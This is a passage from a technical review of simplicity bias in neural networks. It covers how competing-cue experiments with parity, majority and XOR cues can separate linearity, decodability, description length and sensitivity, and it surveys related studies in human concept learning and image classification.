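The experimenter can make pretraining easier in two ways that these studies did not use. One is to hold the 17 bits outside the parity at 0 at first, which leaves only 256 patterns, few enough for the network to learn them all, and then gradually make those bits random. The other is to add temporary outputs for the parity of the first two, four and six bits, so that training rewards partial progress. Neither method is certain to work. A network that has memorised the 256 patterns might fail once the other bits vary, so the experimenter should confirm that it computes the parity on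 new random strings before starting the competition.

If eight bits prove too many, a parity of five would be enough, because it only has to be more sensitive than the signed majority, and its average sensitivity would be 5 against 4.03. Shortening the signed majority to 15 bits would lower its average sensitivity to 3.14, so a parity of four bits, which transformers have learned in longer strings, would still be the more sensitive cue. But describing the signed majority would then take only 15 bits, against 3.6 for a parity of four adjacent bits out of 15, so the prediction from description length would depend more on the choice of description language.

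The competition phase must also have no random bit flips. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping after the experimenter sets the label, the eight-bit parity matches the label 92.5% of the time and the majority of 25 bits about 96%. Parity, the more sensitive cue, is then less predictive, so a win for the majority could reflect accuracy instead of simplicity.

Peters and colleagues trained networks on data with this kind of noise, choosing a target function so that a much less sensitive function predicted the data almost as well. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, but learned the target when the training loss included a penalty for low sensitivity. LSTMs learned neither, because they memorised the training data. The result supports a preference for low sensitivity in transformers, but the less sensitive function could also be more linear or have a shorter description. The same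 penalty might be useful in pair 3. If average sensitivity decides the network's choice there, a penalty of the right strength should move it from the signed majority to the parity, though only a narrow range of strengths worked in their experiment.

### Pretraining also shortens the description

In pairs 2 and 3, pretraining is supposed to change decodability without changing description length. This holds if the experimenter fixes the code in advance, but not if description length is measured relative to the network, as with the prequential code. A network that already computes cue B needs only a few examples to connect it to the label, so its prequential code for cue B becomes much shorter.

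The prequential version would then predict B in pairs 2 and 3, and probably A, the quicker cue to learn, in pair 1. This gives ABB, the same pattern as decodability. If the experimenter instead measures the prequential code before pretraining, cue A should be quicker to learn in every pair, giving AAA, the same pattern as linearity. Either way, the design cannot separate the prequential version from one of the other measures.

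BAB would be evidence that networks prefer cues with a short description in a language chosen independently of the network. If BAB doesn't occur, that would not count against the hypothesis that description length should be relative to the learner, because that hypothesis never predicted BAB. This limits what the three pairs can establish.

ABB could also result from the side effect of pretraining mentioned in the section on decodability. The network might choose B because its weights already lie close to a solution that uses B, regardless of what a probe can read. Comparing networks pretrained for different lengths of time could test this. If decodability is responsible, the choice should switch at about the point where probes start to read cue B more easily than cue A. A switch well before or after that point would suggest that something else about pretraining matters.

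### Longer blocks need longer parities

With 25-bit blocks, the differences in description length are small enough that a change of language could reverse them. In pair 3, the difference is about 21 bits, or less than three characters of source code. Longer blocks increase the difference, but they also raise the majority's average sensitivity.

At 101 bits, the majority's average sensitivity is 8.04, slightly more than the eight-bit parity's 8. Average sensitivity would then favour the parity in pair 3, and its prediction would change from BBA to BBB. That pattern matches none of the four measures at 25 bits, and it is the same as the predictions of polynomial degree and maximum sensitivity. The parity therefore has to cover more bits as the block grows.

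| Block length | Signed majority's code | Majority's average sensitivity | Shortest parity that is more sensitive | Parity about twice as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 bits | 4.03 | 5 bits | 8 bits |
| 49 | 49 bits | 5.61 | 6 bits | 11 bits |
| 101 | 101 bits | 8.04 | 9 bits | 16 bits |
| 401 | 401 bits | 15.99 | 16 bits | 32 bits |

To keep the same sensitivity ratio, the number of parity bits must grow with the square root of the block length. A 101-bit block therefore needs a 16-bit parity, which has 65,536 patterns instead of 256 and would probably be much harder for a network to learn. Blocks of 49 bits look like a reasonable compromise, because the eight-bit parity is still more sensitive than the majority (8 against 5.61) and the gap in description length is about 44 bits, or five to six characters.

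Pairs 1 and 2 don't have this problem, because longer blocks make the majority more sensitive without changing the sensitivity of XOR or the lookup table. With blocks of 101 bits, the gap in description length grows by about 72 bits in pair 1 but only about 8 bits in pair 2. Using a six-bit table would widen the gap in pair 2 more than using a longer block, provided the network can tell a plain majority from a signed one. In a fully connected network, the majority effectively takes 101 bits to describe at that length and the six-bit table takes only 91, so the table would be simpler by description length.

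## Controls and analysis that such an experiment needs

A network can come to rely on a cue for reasons unrelated to simplicity, such as the cue's position in the input. Before attributing that reliance to one of the four measures, an experimenter has to make the two cues equal in every other respect, or at least record how they differ.

### What to equalise

| Property | What the experimenter does |
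|---|---|
| Predictivity | Makes both cues match every training label, and counts the matches in the finished data |
| Label balance | Uses cues that equal 1 on half of all inputs |
| Number of input positions | Gives both cues blocks of the same length, and records how many bits in each block matter |
| Position in the sequence | Scatters the bits of both blocks at random, or runs both orders |
| Input scale | Codes the bits of both blocks with the same two values |
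| Learnability | Trains the network on each cue alone, with the same budget |

An unbalanced cue, one that takes one value more often than the other, can give the network an extra clue to the label. The grouped cue from the previous section is 1 when each of five groups of bits contains a 1, which happens on 85% of inputs. If the experimenter picks the label by coin toss and then draws a string whose cue matches it, about half the strings come from the other 15% of inputs, which contain more 0s on average. Each of the 25 bits then matches the label about 55% of the time, so the network could do better than chance with a weighted sum of the bits.

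Label balance affects people too. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested people on 41 kinds of logical rule about objects with three or four features. When a rule split the objects into unequal groups, people did better if the smaller group was labelled as examples of the concept. The size of this advantage did not depend on the rule's complexity.

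A cue's position can matter even when the cues are otherwise equal. Lampinen and colleagues found that when a transformer reports several cues one after another, it tends to represent the earlier ones more strongly. Using a single output label avoids that effect, but the order of the input blocks might have a similar one.

### Learning each cue alone

If a network cannot learn a parity even when it is the only cue, the network will rely on any competing cue it can learn, and that result is not evidence about which cue it prefers. The experimenter should therefore first train separate networks on each cue, with the other cue's block randomized, using the same number of examples and training steps as in the competing-cue experiment.

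Accuracy on the training examples isn't enough to settle whether a network has learned the cue. Paren trained a small transformer on the parity of nine bits hidden among 18, with these results:

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
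| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples the network memorised the data. With 80,000 examples and the shorter budget, it didn't learn even the training examples. Whether the network can learn the same parity therefore depends on the budget.

Paren's results are fairly encouraging for the eight-bit parity in pair 3, since both the transformer and a fully connected network reliably learned the parity of eight bits out of 16 from 8,000 examples. But when every batch contained new random strings, the transformer failed on anything longer than the parity of five bits out of ten. An experimenter who generates fresh data for every batch, as is common with bit strings, could easily conclude that the parity is unlearnable. Paren also found that it helped to use only a tenth of the training set for the first 90% of training and the full set after that.

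### Why learning time matters

The experimenter should also record how many steps the network takes to learn each cue alone, because a difference in speed could by itself explain which cue the network chooses. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the correction from each example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, which starts at about 50%. Once the network has learned the faster cue and gives the right label a probability of 99%, the corrections are only 2% of their original size, so the network has little left from which to learn the slower cue.

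All four measures could be related to learning speed, so the simpler cue may win only because it is learned faster. Where possible, the experimenter should include some pairs of cues with matched learning times. For instance, lengthening the block of a signed majority should make it slower to learn, which could bring its learning time closer to that of a parity. This also changes the majority's description length and average sensitivity, so the experimenter has to recompute both and check that the measures still disagree.

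Matching cues on learning speed can also remove the effect being studied. If training favours insensitive cues because it learns them faster, average sensitivity will predict the winner in unmatched pairs but not in matched ones. Both results are worth reporting, because unmatched pairs test whether a measure predicts the choice at all, and matched pairs test whether it does so for reasons other than learning speed.

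### Swapping the blocks and the pretraining

The simplest swap is to run each pair twice, once with cue A in the first input block and once with it in the second. Suppose the majority's choice score is 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average, 0.7, is the better estimate of the preference for the majority, and position moves the score by 0.2 either way. A fully connected network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike, so a consistent difference between positions in such a network would suggest a mistake in the code.

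Pairs 2 and 3 also need a swap of the pretraining. The experimenter should run four versions of each:

- pretraining on cue B, as planned;
- pretraining on cue A instead;
- no pretraining;
- pretraining for the same number of steps on an unrelated cue, computed from other bits of block B.

Linearity, description length and average sensitivity predict the same winner in all four versions. Decodability predicts that the cue the probes read more easily will win, which will probably be B in the first version and A in the second and third. The fourth version checks for general effects of pretraining, such as larger weights. If the network switched to B as often in the fourth version as in the planned one, the switch would have little to do with the network's ability to read cue B.

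### Fixing the measures in advance

Each measure has several versions, and some reverse the ranking of a pair, so the experimenter should write down the exact version before training any network. For the three pairs, the versions in the table of five cues are enough for every measure except decodability, as long as the plan also lists the families that the code covers.

Decodability can be measured in a different network from the one whose choice the experimenter wants to predict. The experimenter could pretrain 20 networks in the same way, probe ten, and run the competition on the other ten. This avoids part of the objection that measuring description length by training is circular, because the measurement can't reflect anything that happened during the competition. The written plan should name the layer, the type of probe and the number of examples the probe gets. Accuracy alone may not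 be informative, because the single-bit cue in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments could be decoded with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

Probing again after the competition shows whether the hidden layers still carry the losing cue. If they do, the output layer isn't using it. If they don't, they either never computed it or have lost it. Only the probe reading from before the competition should count as a predictor.

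### The same problem in human concept learning

Psychologists have compared complexity measures on small logical rules for decades. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people sort eight objects, which differed in three two-valued features, into two groups of four. There are only six ways to do this, apart from relabelling the features. The six types include both cues from the five-bit experiment, XOR (type II) and majority (type IV), although people learned one rule at a time.

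The formula lengths in the table come from Feldman, who counted the feature names in the shortest formula he could find. The linearity and sensitivity figures are new calculations.

| Type | Rule | Best threshold rule | Formula length | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | one feature | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| II | XOR of two features | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| III | the third feature decides which of the other two counts | 87.5% | 6 (4 is possible) | 1.5 |
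| IV | majority of three features | 100% | 6 (5 is possible) | 1.5 |
| V | one feature, inverted when the other two are both 1 | 87.5% | 6 | 2 |
| VI | parity of three features | 75% | 10 | 3 |

Adults in the original study found type I easiest, then II, then III, IV and V about equally hard, and VI hardest. Feldman pointed out that his formula lengths give exactly this order. But he found the formulas with heuristics, and two of them aren't the shortest. Type III, for example, needs only four feature names, because it equals 1 when the third feature is 0 and the first is 1, or when the third and second are both 1. With the shorter formulas, type III should be as easy as type II, but people found it harder. Over all 41 kinds of rule, formula length and the choice of which group to label as examples together explained about half of the variation in people's performance.

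Other learners give a different order. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reviews experiments in which the features were hard to tell apart, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour. From easiest to hardest, the order was I, IV, III, V, II, VI, so majority (type IV) was easier than XOR (type II). Studies of children and of four rhesus monkeys also found type II harder than whichever of types III, IV and V they tested. Apart from ties, linearity and average sensitivity both fit this order, and neither fits the original one. The data therefore count against formula length for these learners but can't distinguish linearity from average sensitivity.

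Pape and colleagues proposed a measure that fits both orders. It adds up the uncertainty about an object's group that remains after someone learns one feature, two features and so on. Using the most informative set of features at each step gives the first order, and averaging over all the sets gives the second. They justify the switch by arguing that adults can pick out the useful features when these are easy to tell apart. Still, a measure that needs a different version to explain each result is less impressive than one that predicted both. A simplicity measure would have the same weakness if the experimenter chose its version after seeing which cue won.

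In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 participants and a two-layer network learn rules about three features. Both relied on a single feature at first, and the sensitivity of the rules they followed rose as they learned. This result does not favour sensitivity over the others in the table, because a single feature is the simplest rule on every measure.

### Regression over many pairs

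Three cue pairs can only show which measure matches the winners. To estimate how much each measure matters, the experimenter can sample many pairs and fit a regression:

log odds of choosing A = β<sub>1</sub>ΔL + β<sub>2</sub>ΔD + β<sub>3</sub>ΔK + β<sub>4</sub>ΔS.

The fit uses the differences between the two cues in linearity, decodability, description length and average sensitivity. Each difference is signed so that a positive value means cue A is simpler, and all four are scaled to the same spread. The fit has no constant term because which cue is called A is arbitrary. If one cue wins nearly every run, the estimated effects grow without limit, so the fit needs a penalty on large effects.

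The three pairs can't determine all four effects in this regression. If each measure scores +1 when it favours A and −1 when it favours B, the four scores add up to zero on every pair, so adding the same amount to all four effects changes no prediction. Adding a fourth pair on which all the measures agree solves this, because any two measures then agree on two pairs and disagree on two, which makes their scores uncorrelated. One such pair is a single bit against the parity of eight bits anywhere in the block. This pair can't separate the measures on its own.

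If two measures have a correlation of r across the sampled pairs, the variance of each one's estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the experiment needs more data to estimate the effects with the same precision.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Pairs needed to match 100 uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 278 |
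| 0.95 | 10.3 | 1,026 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 5,025 |

With four measures the cost is higher. If every two of them have a correlation of 0.95, the variance is 15 times as large.

The sum of the effects of two correlated measures is easy to estimate, but the difference is not. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimated difference is 39 times that of the sum. An experiment could therefore show that linearity or decodability matters while giving little evidence about which.

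Measurement error makes this worse, because a regression can attribute the effect of a measure estimated with noisy probes to a correlated measure that the experimenter can calculate exactly. Suppose decodability alone determines the outcome, its correlation with linearity is 0.9, and the probes add an error with a quarter of the variance of the true values. A linear regression with unlimited data then estimates an effect of 0.51 for linearity and 0.43 for decodability, although the true effects are 0 and 1. More pairs wouldn't fix this, so the experimenter has to measure decodability more precisely, by averaging over more networks, or choose pairs across which the two measures are less correlated.

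### Choosing pairs on which the measures disagree

The experimenter can reduce the correlation between the measures before training anything, by generating thousands of candidate pairs, calculating the measures for each, and keeping a few dozen on which they disagree. Rules sampled without this selection may not separate the measures well. Pape and colleagues compared their measure with two rivals on human results for six families of small rules. The rank correlations with the human order were all between 0.79 and 1, and none of the three measures was best in every family.

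Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, used the same idea to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Nine networks could all recognise ordinary handwritten digits, so ordinary digits could hardly tell them apart. Golan and colleagues took two networks at a time, started from random noise and adjusted the image until one network saw, say, a 7 and the other a 3. The score they maximised was essentially

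min{P<sub>1</sub>(7), P<sub>2</sub>(3)},

where P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two networks give to those digits. Whatever a person sees in such an image, at least one of the networks must be wrong about it. Thirty people judged 720 of these images along with 100 ordinary digits. The best predictor of their answers was a network that models what each digit looks like, and no network explained the answers fully.

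The cue pairs in a competing-cue experiment correspond to the images in Golan and colleagues' study, the measures to the rival models, and the trained network to the person. Golan and colleagues tested all nine networks on every image, including images designed to separate two other networks. Likewise, the experimenter should calculate all four measures for every cue pair, not only the two that the pair is meant to separate.

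Golan and colleagues describe a better criterion, choosing the image expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, but they judged it too difficult to apply to complex vision networks. It is easy to apply to four measures when each favors one option in each pair. If the measures are equally likely at the start, there are two bits of uncertainty. A pair removes one bit if it splits the measures two against two, 0.81 bits if it splits them one against three, and none if they all agree. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review that connects controversial stimuli to this kind of optimal design.

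*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends first simulating the rival theories on the chosen design, to check that the analysis can identify the right one. For the three pairs, a short calculation is enough. If noise has a 10% chance of reversing each pair's result, the results match the right measure 73% of the time, no measure 24% of the time, and a wrong measure 3% of the time.

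### Seeds and blended solutions

For a single cue pair, the unit of analysis is the training run, not the test input. Suppose seven of ten networks follow the majority cue on every conflict input and three follow the parity cue, with 10,000 conflict inputs per network. Treating the 100,000 answers as independent gives a choice score of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.0015. Treating only the ten networks as independent gives a standard error of 0.14, and a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time if each network chose either cue with equal probability.

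Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't replace sampling more cues. Ten networks trained on one signed majority might all be responding to something peculiar about its signs. Suppose cue pairs and seeds each contribute a variance of 1 to the results. With 100 training runs, the average has a variance of 0.11 if there are ten pairs with ten seeds each, and 0.02 if there are 100 pairs with one seed each.

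Some networks will use both cues. A plausible blend counts the votes in the majority's block and adds a fixed number for the XOR's choice, so that the XOR decides only when the vote is close. If it decides only the 13–12 votes, the majority's choice score is 0.69, which could be mistaken for a mild preference or a mixture of two kinds of network. Plotting the score against the winning margin would reveal the blend, because the score would jump from 0 to 1 as the margin grew. The experimenter should also report the two kinds of conflict input separately, because some networks treat them differently. For example, the network from the first section that outputs 1 whenever either cue is 1 gets a majority score of 1 when the majority is 1 and the XOR is 0, and a score of 0 in the opposite case.

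### What went wrong with shape against texture

The best-known cue-conflict test for images shows the problems that can arise without these controls. A style-transfer program produced its 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kim and colleagues object to these images as well as to the ratio the test reports (see the first section).

The cues are often hard to recognise. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured how well people agreed about each cue, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. A network that ignores an unrecognisable texture hasn't shown a preference for shape. For bit strings, the equivalent control is to require the network to learn each cue alone.

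Another problem is that the test considers only a preselected set of labels, so a network whose first guess is "rabbit" can get credit for its second guess, "cat". For a set of standard convolutional networks, accuracy on these images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when all labels counted, but 20% and 30% with the restricted set. An experiment with only two labels doesn't have this problem, but one with more labels would.

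The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of image networks with fewer and fewer bits, from 32 down to 2. As accuracy fell, the measured preference for shape rose on the conflict test, but sensitivity to both shape and texture declined on their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS.

REFINED-BIAS uses images of pure shapes and pure textures, and scores how highly the network ranks the right label among all possible labels. Because each image contains only one cue, the benchmark measures how well a network recognises each cue but not which one it follows when they conflict. Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that it detects greater reliance on shape after training methods meant to increase it. That is reasonable for shape and texture, but no one knows the right answer for the simplicity measures, so simulated networks with a known preference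 are a better check for them.

### When the answer depends on the architecture

Kim and colleagues also found that the conflict test supported opposite conclusions depending on what varied. When only the training method varied, networks that relied more on texture were more accurate, but when only the architecture varied, those that relied more on shape were more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this reversal to the test, since REFINED-BIAS linked shape preference to accuracy in both comparisons. But a real relationship could also differ within and between architectures, so a competing-cue experiment should vary the architecture and the training settings separately.

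If linearity determines which cue fully connected networks follow and average sensitivity determines it for transformers, a regression that pools the two architectures will show a moderate effect for both measures, which describes neither architecture. The experimenter should estimate the effects separately for each architecture and then compare them.

The comparison is only fair if the networks are otherwise similar, which is hard to arrange. Paren found that transformers handled noisy labels better than fully connected networks but had more trouble with long parities. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and extra regularisation, and Paren cautions that the differences reflect these choices as well as the architecture. An experimenter can at least run several sizes and learning rates of each architecture, and compare only on cue pairs where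 every network learned each cue when trained on it alone.

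## How close image experiments come

The best-known evidence of simplicity bias comes from image experiments, but most of them use cues on which the four measures probably agree. The experiments that come closest to separating the measures gradually vary one property of a cue, such as the size of an object or the number of patterns a network must memorise.

### Colour, scale, shape and texture

Scimeca and colleagues built their training images from DSprites, a collection of drawings of triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background, and added colour. Each of the three labels went with one colour, one size, one shape and one orientation, so all four cues predicted the label perfectly. The object's position varied at random. They trained the three kinds of network mentioned in the section on description length, each from ten random starts.

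All three networks relied most on colour, but only ResNet20, a small convolutional network, used the other cues enough to show an order of preference.

| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network that fits it | Rank in ResNet20's preferences | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

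Scimeca and colleagues attribute ResNet20's preferences to description length, which they estimate by the network sizes in the second column. A random ordering of four cues would match those preferences only one time in 24. The evidence is a little weaker than that. None of the networks they tried could fit the orientation labels to within 1% error, so ResNet20 may have neglected orientation because it couldn't learn it well. A random ordering of the other three cues would match one time in six.

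The intermediate step in their explanation is that a simple cue should correspond to more settings of the weights than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at one of them. The last column is relevant to this step. Scimeca and colleagues took a network that relied on a given cue, moved its weights in a random direction, retrained it on the ambiguous images, and measured how far they had to move the weights before the network stopped relying on the cue. By this measure, shape has a larger basin than scale, although scale needs the smaller network and wins the competition. Random perturbations measure volume only crudely, so this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't support the intermediate step for that pair. Scimeca and colleagues also found that colour-based solutions lie in flatter regions of the loss. Hahn and Rofin link flatness to low sensitivity,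 at least in transformers, so this finding also fits a sensitivity account.

The other three measures probably rank these cues in much the same way, though nobody has calculated them. The first section explained why for colour and shape. An image's total brightness rises with the object's area, so a weighted sum of the pixels gives some information about scale, though differences in colour and shape make it less precise. It gives little information about orientation. Colour and size also survive blurring better than the angle of an edge does, so sensitivity to fine detail should follow the same order.

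Photographs add another difficulty because they may contain cues that nobody has labelled. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled for ethnicity, gender and age, networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three cues could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all three agreed, so the networks had presumably found another cue.

Hermann and Lampinen ran a similar competition with colour, shape and texture. In 4,900 training images, two of the properties predicted the label perfectly and the third was random. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Hermann and Lampinen attribute these preferences to the properties' decodability, which followed the same order before training. They tested only two pairs, so random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

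The result is also less direct than a choice score, because Hermann and Lampinen measured the preference by probing the trained networks for each property. Probes could read colour perfectly before training, so a high colour score afterwards shows little. The drop in shape's decodability, described in the section on decodability, is better evidence.

Colour against shape is the confounded pair from the first section. Shape against texture is slightly more informative, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot compute either cue when objects move and rotate. But a network could recognise the textures only from fine detail in patches of about 10 by 10 pixels, whereas the shapes filled much larger areas. Ranking the two cues by image frequency therefore gives the same order as ranking them by decodability.

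Hermann and Lampinen's images of a large letter made of small letters would make a better test. Each cue is a letter's identity, and probes can decode both fairly well from an untrained AlexNet, so the cues would be roughly matched in description length and decodability. A strong preference for the large or small letter would have to come from something else, such as image frequency. They used these images only to study what a network represents before and after it learns one of the letters.

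### Counting straight cuts

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built cues whose complexity they could set exactly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a cue. A linear cue is positive for one label and negative for the other. In a k-slab cue, the two labels occupy k alternating stretches of the number line, so a classifier needs k − 1 cuts to separate them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues rank the cues by the number of cuts needed, which is one of the versions of linearity described earlier.

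Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on data with one linear cue and 49 five-slab cues, all perfectly predictive. The networks relied on the linear cue alone. Shuffling it across the test inputs reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab cues had no effect. Fully connected networks ignored the slabs even with 249 slab cues. Without the linear cue, the networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples. When the linear cue was uninformative for 10% of examples, fully connected networks still followed it and got about 95% of the test inputs right, although they could have got 100% by using the seven-slab cues that were also present.

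A theorem in the same work shows how this happens in a network with one hidden layer, a linear cue with the values −1 and 1, and a three-slab cue with the values −1, 0 and 1. The mechanism is easiest to see in the first training step:

1. The change in a unit's weight on a cue is proportional to the average of label × cue value, over the examples that switch the unit on.
2. For the linear cue, this product is the same for every example, so the changes add up.
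3. For the slab cue, one label always has the value 0 and contributes nothing. The other has −1 and 1 equally often, and these cancel.

The weights on the slab cue therefore barely move. By the end, the weights on the linear cue are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The theorem holds even when the gap between the two labels is much narrower along the linear cue than along the slab cue, so a difference in scale can't explain this difference in weights.

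This supports linearity for the contest between linear and slab cues, but it doesn't explain why networks also preferred five-slab cues to seven-slab cues. If the slabs are symmetric around zero, neither kind correlates with the label, so the first step favours neither. If each label's examples are spread evenly over its slabs, the best single threshold is 66.7% accurate on five slabs and 62.5% on seven, so linearity ranks them in the right order, though by a small margin. The other measures also rank them correctly. Each extra cut makes the cue change once more as the input moves along the line, which increases one kind of function frequency, and it adds one more number to the description. A probe on an untrained layer also needs to combine more units to reproduce the extra changes.

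The image version stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Images with the first label show a 0 and a car, and images with the second show a 1 and a truck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that researchers use such composite images because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and composites make it easier to say what the features are.

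Four kinds of image network relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy telling cars from trucks without the digit, so the photograph was slightly less predictive in practice as well as more complex. The digit is simpler on all four measures because a 0 is empty in the middle and a 1 is not, so a few pixels are almost enough to tell them apart. Digits also have high contrast and always sit in about the same place, so the scale of the signal could also explain why the networks relied on them.

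Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, re-analysed these images using the network's weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. During training, a few strong patterns usually come to dominate, which gives the matrix a low effective rank. Yunis proposes defining simplicity bias as this tendency toward low rank.

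To test the idea, Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on the composite images, recorded the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, and trained a new network that could not use them. Further rounds blocked more directions. In the first round, swapping the digits while leaving the label alone produced nearly 100% error, and swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles raised the error above 70%, so the network now depended on the photograph. Blocking directions without regard to the matrix structure failed, as did training with Muon, an optimiser that gives more weight to weaker directions.

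The experiment shows that the network's use of the digit depends on a few strong directions in its weights, but not why the network learned to rely on the digit. By the later rounds the procedure had destroyed most of the digit's signal, and Shah and colleagues had already found that networks can learn the photographs when no digit is present. Rank also explains the slab results poorly. A seven-slab cue depends on a single direction of the input, as the linear cue does, so a network with one hidden layer can compute either with weight matrices of rank one. The two cues tie on rank, yet networks strongly prefer the linear one.

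### Making one cue larger

An experimenter can also keep the kind of cue the same and vary how strongly it appears in the image. Hermann and colleagues did this with a circle and a square at random positions. Each object's colour carried one cue, and its size determined how available that cue was. When both colours matched the label 90% of the time, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, and more so as the difference in size grew. When the larger object had four times the availability of the smaller one, the network over-relied on it even when its colour was less predictive.

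Because the cues are imperfect, the best possible classifier would use both, so a raw choice score would be misleading. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's. The difference is the part of the network's preference that predictivity doesn't explain.

Their theory for wide two-layer networks, mentioned earlier for equally predictive cues, also covers unequally predictive ones. If a is the scale of a cue and μ is the distance of each label's average from zero, in units of the cue's spread, the network relies more on the cue with the larger a × μ. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network should therefore rely more on the less predictive cue once that cue's scale is about 24% larger. The theory predicts which cue the network relies on more but not by how much, since the difference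 between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity they analyse.

Description length is nearly fixed in the circle-and-square experiment, because "the colour of the circle" and "the colour of the square" are about equally long in any natural language for describing images. This is an advantage over experiments that set colour against shape. Linearity does vary, because the objects move around, so a weighted sum of pixels can't easily tell the circle's pixels from the square's, and the larger object dominates the total. A larger object also makes a cue less sensitive to changes in any one patch. The version of the experiment that rescales numbers instead of objects keeps linearity fixed, which leaves decodability, slope and learning speed as possible explanations.

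In photographs, the experimenter can't set the scale of a cue directly. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on pictures of birds against land or water backgrounds, with the bird 99% predictive. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and they relied on the bird more when it was larger or when the background lost its colour or some of its patches. These changes suggest what makes a background available. But Hermann and colleagues inferred from the networks' use of the background that it was already more available, which is the circular reasoning described in the first section.

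In later experiments by Lim and colleagues, measured availability rose when a shortcut matched the label more often, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. On bird photographs containing two shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect the one that the network learned more slowly.

### An adjustable number of patterns

Marty and colleagues come nearest to varying description length by itself. They constructed each image in their benchmark as follows:

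1. The image shows a handwritten digit. The label is 1 if the digit is 5 or more and 0 otherwise, except that the experimenter flips a chosen share of the labels.
2. The image belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In the first, images with label 1 are red and those with label 0 are green. In the second, the colours are the other way round.
3. The rightmost column of 32 pixels carries a random two-valued pattern, the watermark. Each environment has its own bank of K patterns.

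The digit is a cue with adjustable accuracy. The accuracy of colour alone depends on how unequally the images are split between the two environments. If three quarters come from one environment, colour matches the label 75% of the time. The watermark alone carries no information about the label, since it identifies only the environment. Together with colour, it determines the label exactly, because red means 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. This XOR of colour and environment is the most complex cue, and to use it the network must learn which of the 2K patterns belongs to which bank.

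Marty and colleagues' theory, introduced in the section on description length, also predicts when a network will switch cues. If two cues have description lengths L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub>, and their corrections cost ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> bits per label, the totals are equal at

N = (L<sub>2</sub> − L<sub>1</sub>) / (ℓ<sub>1</sub> − ℓ<sub>2</sub>)

examples. Below this number the network should use the shorter cue, and above it the more accurate one. For instance, a digit cue that is right 85% of the time costs 0.61 bits per label. If the watermark cue took 5,000 bits more to describe, the switch would come at about 8,200 examples. The actual calculation also includes partly trained networks, which have shorter descriptions and make more mistakes.

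The researchers estimated each cue's description length by shuffling everything in the images except that cue and computing the prequential code length of a fully connected network with two hidden layers. They then trained networks on the full images with different amounts of data. To find the observed switch, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and looked for the amount of training data at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

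The predicted and observed switching points were close, with a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. In a setting with 75% colour accuracy, a perfectly predictive digit and no watermark, networks used colour when data were scarce and the digit when data were plentiful. In a setting with 15% of labels flipped and 50 patterns per bank, networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark as data increased. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts abrupt switches because it only covers cues used one at a time.

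That figure combines changes in colour accuracy, digit accuracy and bank size, so it doesn't show how well the theory predicts the effect of bank size alone. Pooling can also inflate a correlation. If two groups of settings had averages ten standard deviations apart, and the predictions were useless within each group, the overall correlation would still be 0.96. Here the points also lie near the line where prediction equals observation, so the figure is more informative than the correlation alone. Marty and colleagues write in the text that larger banks should delay the switch, but write in a figure caption that larger banks bring it forward. The caption is probably wrong, because in the formula a longer description for the watermark cue means a later switch.

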